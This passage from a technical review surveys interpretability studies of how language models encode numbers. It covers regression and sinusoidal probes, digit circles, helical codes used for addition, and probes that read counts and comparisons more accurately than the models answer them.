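That accuracy depends on which examples the probe was fitted to. A probe fitted only to ordinary decimals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. For these numbers, which have 2 to 9 digits, an R² of 0.56 means predictions are typically off by a factor of more than 30, by the same calculation as before. Predicting size from the number of digits alone would have given an R² of 0.99. The decimal probe may rely on token count, which doesn't predict size well in scientific notation. Since one probe works well when fitted to both notations, the activations contain a shared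 direction for size, at least with this prompt, but examples in one notation aren't enough to find it.

Yuchi and colleagues also took 5,000 examples from scientific papers, ran each whole paper through the model, and probed the last token of a number. The median relative error for Mistral-7B rose to 19.06 percent, and R² fell to 0.51. If the errors followed a bell curve, these two figures would imply that two thirds of the numbers in the papers lie within a factor of 1.45 of a single value, which is implausible for text full of measurements and powers of ten. More likely, the probe is fairly close on most numbers and very far off on a minority.

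One explanation Yuchi and colleagues offer is that numbers in papers play many different roles, which the model may store in different subspaces, so one linear probe can't cover them all. They attribute the better synthetic result to overfitting to a narrow prompt format. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in Llama 3.2 1B, where probes fitted to synthetic arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to natural text, while probes fitted to natural text worked on both.

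Accuracy also depends on the probe's design. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses probes to predict the next value that Llama-2 will write when it continues a series of numbers. A probe that handles a number's magnitude separately had 41 percent less squared error than an ordinary small neural network. The 19 percent error on scientific papers came from one kind of probe, so a better one might be more accurate on the same activations.

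### When a probe does better than the model's answer

Yuchi and colleagues showed each model one worked example and then asked it which of two numbers was larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but with mixed notation they were correct only 50 to 70 percent of the time (guessing would give 50). A linear classifier fitted to the activation at the prompt's last token picked the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9 percent of cases. The table gives the percentage correct for each model, with two columns for answers after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task).

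| Model | Probe | Model's answer | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
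| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The gap is real, but the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on 8,000 labeled examples, while the model was given only one. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, and the correct answer in the worked example was also second. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in that example, Llama-2 always chose the first. All the models improved when given up to five examples, though the small ones stayed near chance on numbers within about 7 percent of each other. Ordinary fine-tuning on the probe's 8,000 training questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 percent, which closed most of the gap.

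A simple rule also gives a baseline for the probe's score. Yuchi and colleagues generated the pairs separately for each digit length. If both numbers in a pair have the same length, comparing only their first digits, and guessing when those match, gives the right answer 94.4 percent of the time. Several of the probes barely exceed that, and one falls below it.

Results on close pairs are better evidence that the models compare the numbers internally. If the last token held both sizes, a linear probe could compare them itself, because the difference between two logarithms is a weighted sum of them. To test this, Yuchi and colleagues fitted another probe to predict log₂(*a*/*b*), which measures how much larger one number is than the other. It ranked close pairs better than subtracting two separate size readings did. In four of the seven models, the classifier trained only to identify the larger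 number was much more accurate on close pairs than this probe. That suggests these four models had already compared the numbers by the end of the prompt.

A similar gap appears with durations and lengths. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the activations for different values of each in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The distances tracked the ratios between the values, but both models performed at chance when asked to compare two durations or two lengths.

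Larger models answer the mixed-notation question much more accurately. With one worked example, GPT-4.1 was right 94.2 percent of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1 percent. Yuchi and colleagues couldn't probe either model, because OpenAI doesn't release their weights.

### Training the model on the probe's error

If better internal representations lead to better answers, improving the first should improve the second. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by adding the comparison probe's error to the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes:

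total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The probe sat 90 percent of the way through the network, and training adjusted the model and the probe together. Average accuracy rose from 91.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8 percent with the extra loss. In Mistral, Qwen3 and the distilled Qwen model, the extra loss removed more than two thirds of the errors that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy barely changed for Meta's two Llama models in the table, and with 1,600 test questions, differences of less than one percentage point could easily be sampling noise.

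Adding the size probe's loss didn't help. Yuchi and colleagues think this is because the models already represented size very accurately in the synthetic questions. They also found that models with better probes in the first three layers gave more accurate answers before fine-tuning, but seven models are a small sample for a correlation.

The gain from the extra loss shows that directly supervising a comparison inside the network helps training. It isn't evidence that the model bases its answer on the direction the probe uses. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never changed the representations while the model was answering. They also note that they probed only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that their comparison questions all use one template and only positive exponents. The probes also don't account for units, so they can't be used to compare 5 miles with 50 meters.

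### Numbers recalled from training

A model asked for a birth year has to recall the number, since the prompt contains only a name. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained ridge probes to predict the true coordinates and dates of places, people and works from Llama-2 activations at the last token of each name. The results below are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

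| Target | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

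Probes read recalled numbers much less precisely than numbers in the prompt. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020. If their dates were spread evenly, an R² of 0.89 would mean a typical error of about 7 years. The smaller Llama-2 models did worse on all six targets, and nonlinear probes did little or no better than linear ones.

The last two columns test for a possible shortcut. If the model stored only which country a place is in, a probe could still get a high R² by learning each country's central latitude and predicting it for every city there. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by holding out whole blocks, such as a country, a state or a century, and testing the probe on them. Proximity error is the share of other items whose predictions lie closer to an item's true value than its own prediction does, and chance is 0.5. Holding out a century hardly changed this error for death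 years, but holding out a country more than doubled it for world coordinates. The probe put unseen countries in roughly the right direction relative to others but not at the right coordinates, so some of the map probably came from the probe's training data.

A probe may score poorly on a recalled number because the model never learned the fact. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, avoided this problem by predicting the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. They used partial least squares, a regression that first finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the target. In Llama-2-13B, 7 directions out of a possible 5,120 predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation.

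Steering along these directions changed the model's answers. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, but as the steering grew stronger, the model answered 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between steering strength and the year given was 0.84. However, Emneby and colleagues later found that how much a birth-year probe can change the answer depends heavily on its ridge penalty. Population was harder to control, with a correlation of 0.65. For the German town of Zittau, the weakest upward steering changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million. Stronger steering gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which are familiar figures for the populations of China and the world.

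The edits also changed answers to other questions. Edits along the birth-year direction shifted death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that is reasonable, since people born later generally die later. But averaged over all the properties, the correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so an edit affected other properties almost as consistently as the one it targeted. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent large and small in a general way that different properties share.

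*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) found the same overlap in newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A probe fitted to the year a person started work predicted birth years better than a probe fitted to birth years. In Llama 3.1 8B, the work-start probe's predictions had a partial correlation below 0.2 with the year people started work, holding birth year constant, and above 0.4 with birth year, holding the starting year constant, so the probe was mostly picking up when the person was born.

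## In what form are numbers stored?

Zhu and colleagues used regression probes to estimate a number's size along a single direction in the activations. The estimates are close for most numbers but exact for few. Yet Mistral-7B, one of the models they probed, answers most four-digit sums correctly, so its activations must hold more exact information than those probes recover. Later studies recovered that information by assuming that numbers are stored in shapes other than a straight line.

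### Three codes for 47

In a magnitude code, the activation moves along one direction *v* as the number *n* grows. The position along *v* can be *n* itself or its logarithm:

*h* = *c* + *n* *v*  or  *h* = *c* + log₂(*n*) *v*

where *c* stands for everything else in the activation. The logarithmic version puts 47 at 5.555 and 48 at 5.585, only 0.03 apart, while 1 and 2 are a full unit apart.

A digit code represents each decimal place of a number on its own circle. The digit *t* becomes the point (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)), so neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. For 47, the tens digit is at 144 degrees and the units digit is at 252 degrees.

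A helix combines a straight line with circles of several periods:

*h* = *C* *B*(*n*), where *B*(*n*) = [*n*, cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10, 100]

The matrix *C* maps each term in the list to its own direction in the activation. With only one circle, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on lie along an ordinary helix.

| Part of the code | 47 | 48 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear magnitude | 47 | 48 | 57 |
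| Logarithmic magnitude | 5.555 | 5.585 | 5.833 |
| Circle for the tens digit | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−1, 0) |
| Circle for the units digit (helix, period 10) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Helix, period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Helix, period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Helix, period 100 | (−0.98, 0.19) | (−0.99, 0.13) | (−0.90, −0.43) |

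The helix's period-10 circle is identical to the digit code's units circle, but the two codes represent tens differently. On the digit code's tens circle, a number's position stays fixed from 40 to 49 and then jumps 36 degrees at 50. On the helix's period-100 circle, the position moves 3.6 degrees each time the number increases by one.

### Reading one digit at a time

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes of Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 6 percent of the time for the units, 3 percent for the tens and 8 percent for the hundreds. If it had been comparing positions on a number line, it should have made the fewest mistakes when the hundreds differed.

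To look for digits in the model's activations, the researchers took the activation at the last token of each number up to 2,000. They represented each digit as a point on a circle and fitted a linear map from the activation to the point's two coordinates. The angle of the predicted point gives the digit. They fitted the maps on 1,800 numbers, tested them on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated this in other bases, such as base 7, where 47 is written 65.

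From layer 3 onward, base-10 probes had an average accuracy of 91 percent on Llama 3 8B and 92 percent on Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases stayed below about 20 percent. Base 5 did better than the other alternatives, probably because the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. A probe that placed the whole value on a single circle with 2,000 positions was correct less than 1 percent of the time. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, so it would be expected to represent decimal digits. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it has to learn from context that 375 contains a 7.

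These scores show that the digits are decodable, but not that the model arranges them in a circle. The test numbers were new to the probe, but they used the same ten digits as the training numbers, and a linear map can send even ten unrelated vectors to points on a circle.

Levy and Geva tested the circular shape more directly by editing activations. They gave Llama 3 prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe. If the digit is stored on a circle, this moves it to the opposite point, five steps away, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, compared with under 1 percent for a similar edit along a magnitude direction. In about half the cases, the answer was within less than one step of the target, which means less than 10 away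 when the tens digit was edited. These results came from multiplying the edit by 19, the strongest setting at which the model still answered with a number. The model therefore uses the circles to some extent, but probably not as its only record of the number.

### A helix the model can add with

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found stronger causal evidence for the helix. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the matrix *C* to the activations at the token for each number *a*, so that the formula could generate an artificial activation from *a* alone.

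They then tested whether the model could calculate with the artificial version. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, patched in the helix for *a*, and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for *a*. A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, its first nine principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), or a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The table gives the rise in logit at the best layer.

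| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, find *x* | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restored 86 percent of the real activation's effect. A helix fitted with the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix directions harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation. But the principal components did better on three of the five tasks in the table, most clearly in multiplication, where the helix restored only 66 percent, so the activations must hold something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

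Circles are convenient for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. In 47 + 28, the period-10 angles are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5. The period-100 angles, 169.2 and 100.8 degrees, add up to 270 degrees, the position of 75. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that activations at the last token of the prompt fit a helix for the sum, although less well in Llama than in the other two models. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles.

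One proposed reason that models use circles is that a line would have to be extremely precise. A line fitted to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 has an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. For sums below 100, adding numbers by their positions on that line gives the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself is right more than 80 percent of the time. On a circle of ten digits, noise has to rotate a point by more than 18 degrees to change the digit, however large the number is.

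### A linear map and a table of waves

Kadlčík and colleagues built these waves into their probe. The number embeddings they studied come from models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families that have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. The probe gives every integer *i* a score:

score of *i* = (*W*_out *s*_*i*) · (*W*_in *x*)

Here *x* is the embedding, and *s*_*i* is the column of a fixed table that lists the sines and cosines of *i* at many frequencies. The matrix *W*_in reduces *x* to 100 values, and *W*_out maps *s*_*i* to 100 values as well. Training adjusts only the two matrices. The probe's answer is the integer with the highest score.

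This probe is linear in a narrower sense than a regression. Each of the 1,000 scores is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so a single matrix could compute them all, just as the model's final matrix computes a score for every possible next token. But the probe then predicts the integer with the highest score, and that step is nonlinear, so the prediction isn't a weighted sum of the coordinates. The weights also follow a set of waves, not a straight line, as the integer increases.

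The fixed table lets the probe recognize numbers that were not in its training set. A model has only one embedding for 47, so if that embedding is in the test set, an ordinary classifier has no example from which to learn the weights for 47. The sinusoidal probe calculates those weights from the table, using what it learned from the other numbers.

Suppose an embedding stores 47 as positions on four equally strong circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the probe has learned to match them. The probe's score for a number *i* is then the sum of cos(2π(*i* − 47)/*T*) over the four periods *T*. The correct answer scores 4.00 and its neighbor 48 scores 1.12. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 37 and 57, at 3.81 each, because they have the same position as 47 on every circle except the one with period 100.

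GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when it answers a sum with a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 46 percent of cases and 10 too high in 28 percent. The answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that failure to carry doesn't explain them.

A model can also get a digit's parity right when it gets the digit wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer had the same parity as the correct digit 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. That fits a period-2 code that is more robust than the period-10 code, but they didn't look inside the model. Small Llama and Gemma models were at chance.

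In twentyfold cross-validation, Kadlčík and colleagues' probe was nearly perfectly accurate on most models. As a check, they tried it on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, where its accuracy was zero. Regressions that predicted the number's value or its logarithm did much worse than the probe, as did a version of the probe that used a table of binary digits. Regression had a hard task, since its predictions would need an R² of about 0.9999995 for 99 percent of them to round to the correct integer from 0 to 999. It was also prone to overfitting, because each fold had about 950 training numbers, while even the smallest models have 2,048 coordinates per embedding. A ridge penalty might have narrowed the gap.

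OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model gets only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, so it must store numbers well enough to add them. The probe's failure more likely reflects its assumption that numbers are stored as waves than a lack of numerical information in the model.

### How widespread are periodic codes?

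In their follow-up, Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. They ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength and found that all eight models had the same top 63. Embeddings of other words didn't agree in this way. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the figure somewhat overstates the match. They also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

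The researchers then looked beyond embeddings, using numbers in recipes, medical codes, word problems and other ordinary text. Their new probe replaces the fixed table with sine waves whose frequencies, phases and amplitudes it learns. On numbers not seen in training, both kinds of sinusoidal probe were more than 90 percent accurate in most cases. Most of the poor results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted to one middle layer also worked well on others, probably because the residual stream carries the same vector forward.

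Numbers above 999 take several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues recovered the preceding token of the number from the activation at the last token with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

A strong frequency alone is much weaker evidence that a model stores digits than a successful probe is. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. To test whether the peaks meant that a model stored digits, they trained linear classifiers to read the remainder of *n* after division by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier for division by 10 scored 85 on a transformer with 300 million parameters. It stayed at chance on an LSTM,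 an older kind of recurrent network, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and had a stronger period-10 peak.

They prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to succeed. In their construction, the number *r* + 10*m*, where *r* is the last digit, has the one-dimensional embedding *Ar* + *Bm*. The size of the period-10 peak depends only on *A*. With *A* = 1 and *B* = 3, 47 and 61 both have the embedding 19, so no probe can distinguish their last digits. The peak shows that the average embedding varies with the last digit, but embeddings of numbers with the same last digit can also vary enough to overlap with those of other digits.

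Number frequencies alone produce the peaks, but they aren't enough for classifiers to read the digits. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance. The numeral system also has an effect, since models trained only on base-15 addition learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

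### Why different probes find different codes

An activation has thousands of coordinates, so it can store a number's magnitude and its digits in separate directions. Suppose one coordinate stores log₂(*n*) and six others store three digits, each as a point on its own circle. The distance between the activations for two numbers then depends on both their magnitudes and their digits.

| Pair | Distance in magnitude | Distance on the circles |
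|---|---|---|
| 47 and 48 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 47 and 57 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 700 | 8.45 | 2.00 |

A study of these seven coordinates would correctly find mostly digits if it looked at neighboring numbers, and mostly a logarithmic line if it looked at widely spaced ones.

Cacioli used 26 widely spaced numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in the distance between their activations, while the plain difference between the numbers explained 14 to 32 percent. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary, because log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variance and digit count for 8 to 15 percent.

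But the digit count gives only a number's length, not its digits, so this comparison doesn't test the codes that Levy and Geva describe. The chosen numbers also hide the units circle, because 15 of the 16 values above 10 end in 0. Cacioli planned to search for periodic structure only if the other models explained less than 20 percent of the variance at most layers. They never explained less than 68 percent, so Cacioli didn't run the search. The result is good evidence for logarithmic spacing over a wide range, but it doesn't show how much periodic structure the activations hold.

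The method can change the result even when the model and the numbers stay the same. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (*Number Representations in LLMs*, 2025) projected activations for numbers near powers of ten onto a single line, then measured the factor by which the gap between successive powers grows. The factor would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically. With principal components, which ignore the numbers' true values, it was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models. With partial least squares, which uses those values, it was between 1.15 and 14.87. For Mistral-7B, the factor was 1.05 with principal components and 14.87 with partial least squares, although the two methods also used different layers.

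Principal components and distances show which features account for the most variance in the activations. A regression, by contrast, can find a direction that tracks a number's value even if that direction accounts for little of the variance. A circular probe finds only the digits it is fitted to.

A good regression doesn't prove that a separate magnitude direction exists. If each value of each digit has its own independent vector, a weighted sum of the activations can recover each digit exactly. Ten times the tens digit plus the units digit is also a weighted sum, so a regression can get 47 from a code that stores only the digits 4 and 7. This doesn't work if each digit is stored only as a point on a circle, because no weighted sum of the two coordinates gives ten evenly spaced values.

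### Badly encoded numbers and wrong answers

If models calculate with these codes, they should make mistakes on numbers that fit the pattern poorly. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by asking models to add numbers from 1 to 499 and checking how many of the wrong answers involved a number that the sinusoidal probe had misread.

| Model | Wrong sums (%) | Share of wrong sums with a misread number (%) |
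|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 39.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 21.34 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 41.22 |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 8.01 |

These shares should be compared with the share of random pairs that contain a misread number. If a probe misreads 20 percent of all numbers, 36 percent of random pairs will contain at least one of them, so the high shares for OLMo could mostly reflect a weaker probe. For Llama 3 1B, the baseline can be calculated from the four tokens that Kadlčík and colleagues list as misread: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 is in the range of the addition test, and it appears in 0.4 percent of pairs. The share of 4.61 percent is more than ten times that, which suggests a real link between misread numbers and wrong answers. Subtraction covers numbers up to 999, so three of the four tokens can appear, in 0.6 percent of pairs.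 They appeared in only 0.39 percent of the wrong answers, so the link is absent there.

Kadlčík and colleagues also tried to repair the four embeddings. They froze the probe and adjusted each embedding to fit the probe's pattern better, without changing the rest of the model. On additions where one of the four numbers was an input or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. On multiplications it fell from 8.5 to 7.7 percent.

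This is direct evidence that the shape of an embedding affects arithmetic, but it comes from only four tokens in one small model, a scale the paper describes as anecdotal. Most of the errors also remained. Two of the four numbers, 0 and 999, are at the ends of the range, where the probe has neighbors to learn from on only one side. The probe may have misread them for that reason, not because the model encodes them badly. Moving four correctly decoded embeddings by the same distance would help show whether the improvement came from the wave pattern.

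Štefánik and colleagues ran a larger test on the answers. For each possible result from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector that their probe would read as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they blended the vector for the correct answer into its activation. This corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors, and it usually corrected more than vectors made from the older sinusoidal probe did. The intervention requires knowing the correct answer, and they chose the blend strength that worked best for each layer, operation and probe. The results show that the later layers can turn a periodic code into the right output, but not that a faulty code caused the original mistakes.

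## Can a count be read from a model that miscounts?

A count is the simplest quantity that no single token in the prompt contains. To get 3 from "apple apple apple", a model has to combine all three tokens, so a probe can't recover the answer from one token's embedding. Models often miscount, which lets researchers compare the count a probe recovers with the model's wrong answer.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models can count. They gave each model strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, at increasing lengths. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell abruptly, from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a stretch one tenth as long as the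 capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right at almost every length up to 317 and then failed. Across 77 models tested with and without written reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero.

### Reading the count inside six models

Dai and Fan fitted ridge probes to six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The probes predicted the number of items from the activation at the prompt's last token, at four depths. Each test used counts absent from the probe's training data. Within each model's capacity, R² was between 0.94 and 0.999 at every depth, with typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items. Rounding the prediction gave the right count most often in the early layers, 69 to 96 percent of the time depending on the model. By the last layer, this share had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points. The best probe was about as accurate as the model's own answers in three models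 and 19 to 38 percentage points more accurate in the other three.

In a string of identical items, the count rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe could score this well by reading the length alone. To separate the two, Dai and Fan mixed the target item with distractors. Their probes could still read both the count and the length, along nearly perpendicular directions. The six models answered only 10 to 48 percent of these mixed prompts correctly, and in three of them the probe gave the exact count more often than the model did.

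### Past the point of failure

Dai and Fan then applied the same probes, without refitting, to strings slightly longer than each model could count. An accurate reading would rise by 1 with each added item. At the earliest layer they probed, the actual reading rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, the reading fell in all six models as the string grew. Dai and Fan conclude that a weakened signal of the count survives in the early layers and that the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer.

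But the probe itself may fail on longer strings. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-32B on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 9.9 for all of them, and its rounded predictions were never correct. The model gave the correct count for 75 percent of the 12-word lists and 85 percent of the 14-word lists, so its activations must have held information that the probe missed. A probe trained on every length except the one being tested was right more than 70 percent of the time on lists of 11 to 14 words.

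Dai and Fan's results also fit this explanation. Just past each model's capacity, their probes gave the exact count at most 11 percent of the time, less often than the models did. Fitting probes to the longer strings would help show how much of the signal the models had lost. The probe could also cause the reversal at the last layer if the activations follow a curve as the count grows, because a linear probe fitted to one stretch of that curve gives falling readings wherever the curve bends back.

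### A curved count that the model uses

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, maps a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study uses text wrapped to a fixed width, where the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. If a 50-character line already has 42 characters, there is room for "tin" but not for "aluminum". The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters have appeared since the last break.

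A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't represent the count along a single line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance among the averages, and within those six dimensions the averages traced a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix.

The model uses this curve. Removing its main directions greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the six-dimensional component with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

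Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would represent the count badly. First, keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line would require some very large activations, while a curve can keep neighboring counts apart at similar sizes. Second, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line of text, which an attention head does by taking the inner product of two vectors. If each quantity were a position on a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to the count times the width, which keeps growing and doesn't mark the end of the line of text. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the inner product then peaks when the line of text is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the space left.

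The stored count is approximate. Probes that choose among the 150 possible values have a typical error of 5 characters. The curve's importance may also vary with the setting. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a later study of line breaking, found that removing the directions of an idealized helix had little effect over the main range of line widths but increased the error on wider lines.

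Line breaking is common in training text and Claude 3.5 Haiku does it well, so it is a poor guide to tasks where the model miscounts.

### A right probe beside a wrong answer

A probe sometimes gives the right count when the model gives a wrong one. Similarly, Yuchi and colleagues found that probes picked the larger of two numbers more reliably than the models they tested. The model may have the correct count available but fail to output it, or the probe may extract a signal that the model cannot turn into an answer.

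Ait Hou and colleagues asked seven models how many words were in a bracketed list. Qwen2.5-32B often gave an even number when the right answer was odd. The table compares its accuracy on lists of common words with that of a probe on its last layer.

| Words in the list | Probe correct (%) | Model correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 | 100 |
| 11 | 85 | 5 |
| 12 | 75 | 75 |
| 13 | 85 | 25 |
| 14 | 88 | 85 |
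| 15 | 93 | 0 |

Across the seven models, the probe gave the right count for 85 to 96 percent of the lists that the model got wrong. Probes fitted to permuted labels were right about 7 percent of the time, and always guessing the most common count among the errors would have been right 11 to 26 percent of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues also fitted a probe to each model's own answers. On the same errors, it predicted the model's wrong answer only 40 to 76 percent of the time.

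These controls rule out chance but not prompt length as an explanation. In the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues give, each common word is a single token, so a regression on the number of tokens in the prompt would recover the count exactly. A model that represented only the prompt's total length would still have to subtract the length of the instructions to get the count.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) has the same problem. It tested five small models on how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Probes on Llama-3.2-1B reached an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on, but each used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and every extra word lengthened the prompt by one token. Probing the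 embeddings gave an R² of −0.17, exactly the score from predicting each count as the average of the other 12. This baseline had to fail, because every prompt ends in the same token and so has the same embedding at that position.

### Counting repeated actions in video

Video can vary the count while keeping the length fixed. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested models that answer questions about video on clips with 1 to 20 repetitions. The real clips show exercises, and the synthetic ones show simple changes, such as a flashing disc, and always last four seconds. For the two best general models, they trained a linear classifier on 1,000 labeled clips, using the last-layer activation that produces the first token of the model's answer. The table compares the classifier's counts with the models' answers by average error and by how often each came within one of the true count on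 clips with 14 to 20 repetitions.

| Model and clips | Answer: average error | Probe: average error | Answer within one, 14–20 (%) | Probe within one, 14–20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, real | 3.91 | 2.49 | 19.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, real | 7.88 | 3.05 | 4.7 | 39.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, synthetic | 7.75 | 0.62 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic | 7.77 | 0.59 | 0 | 93.5 |

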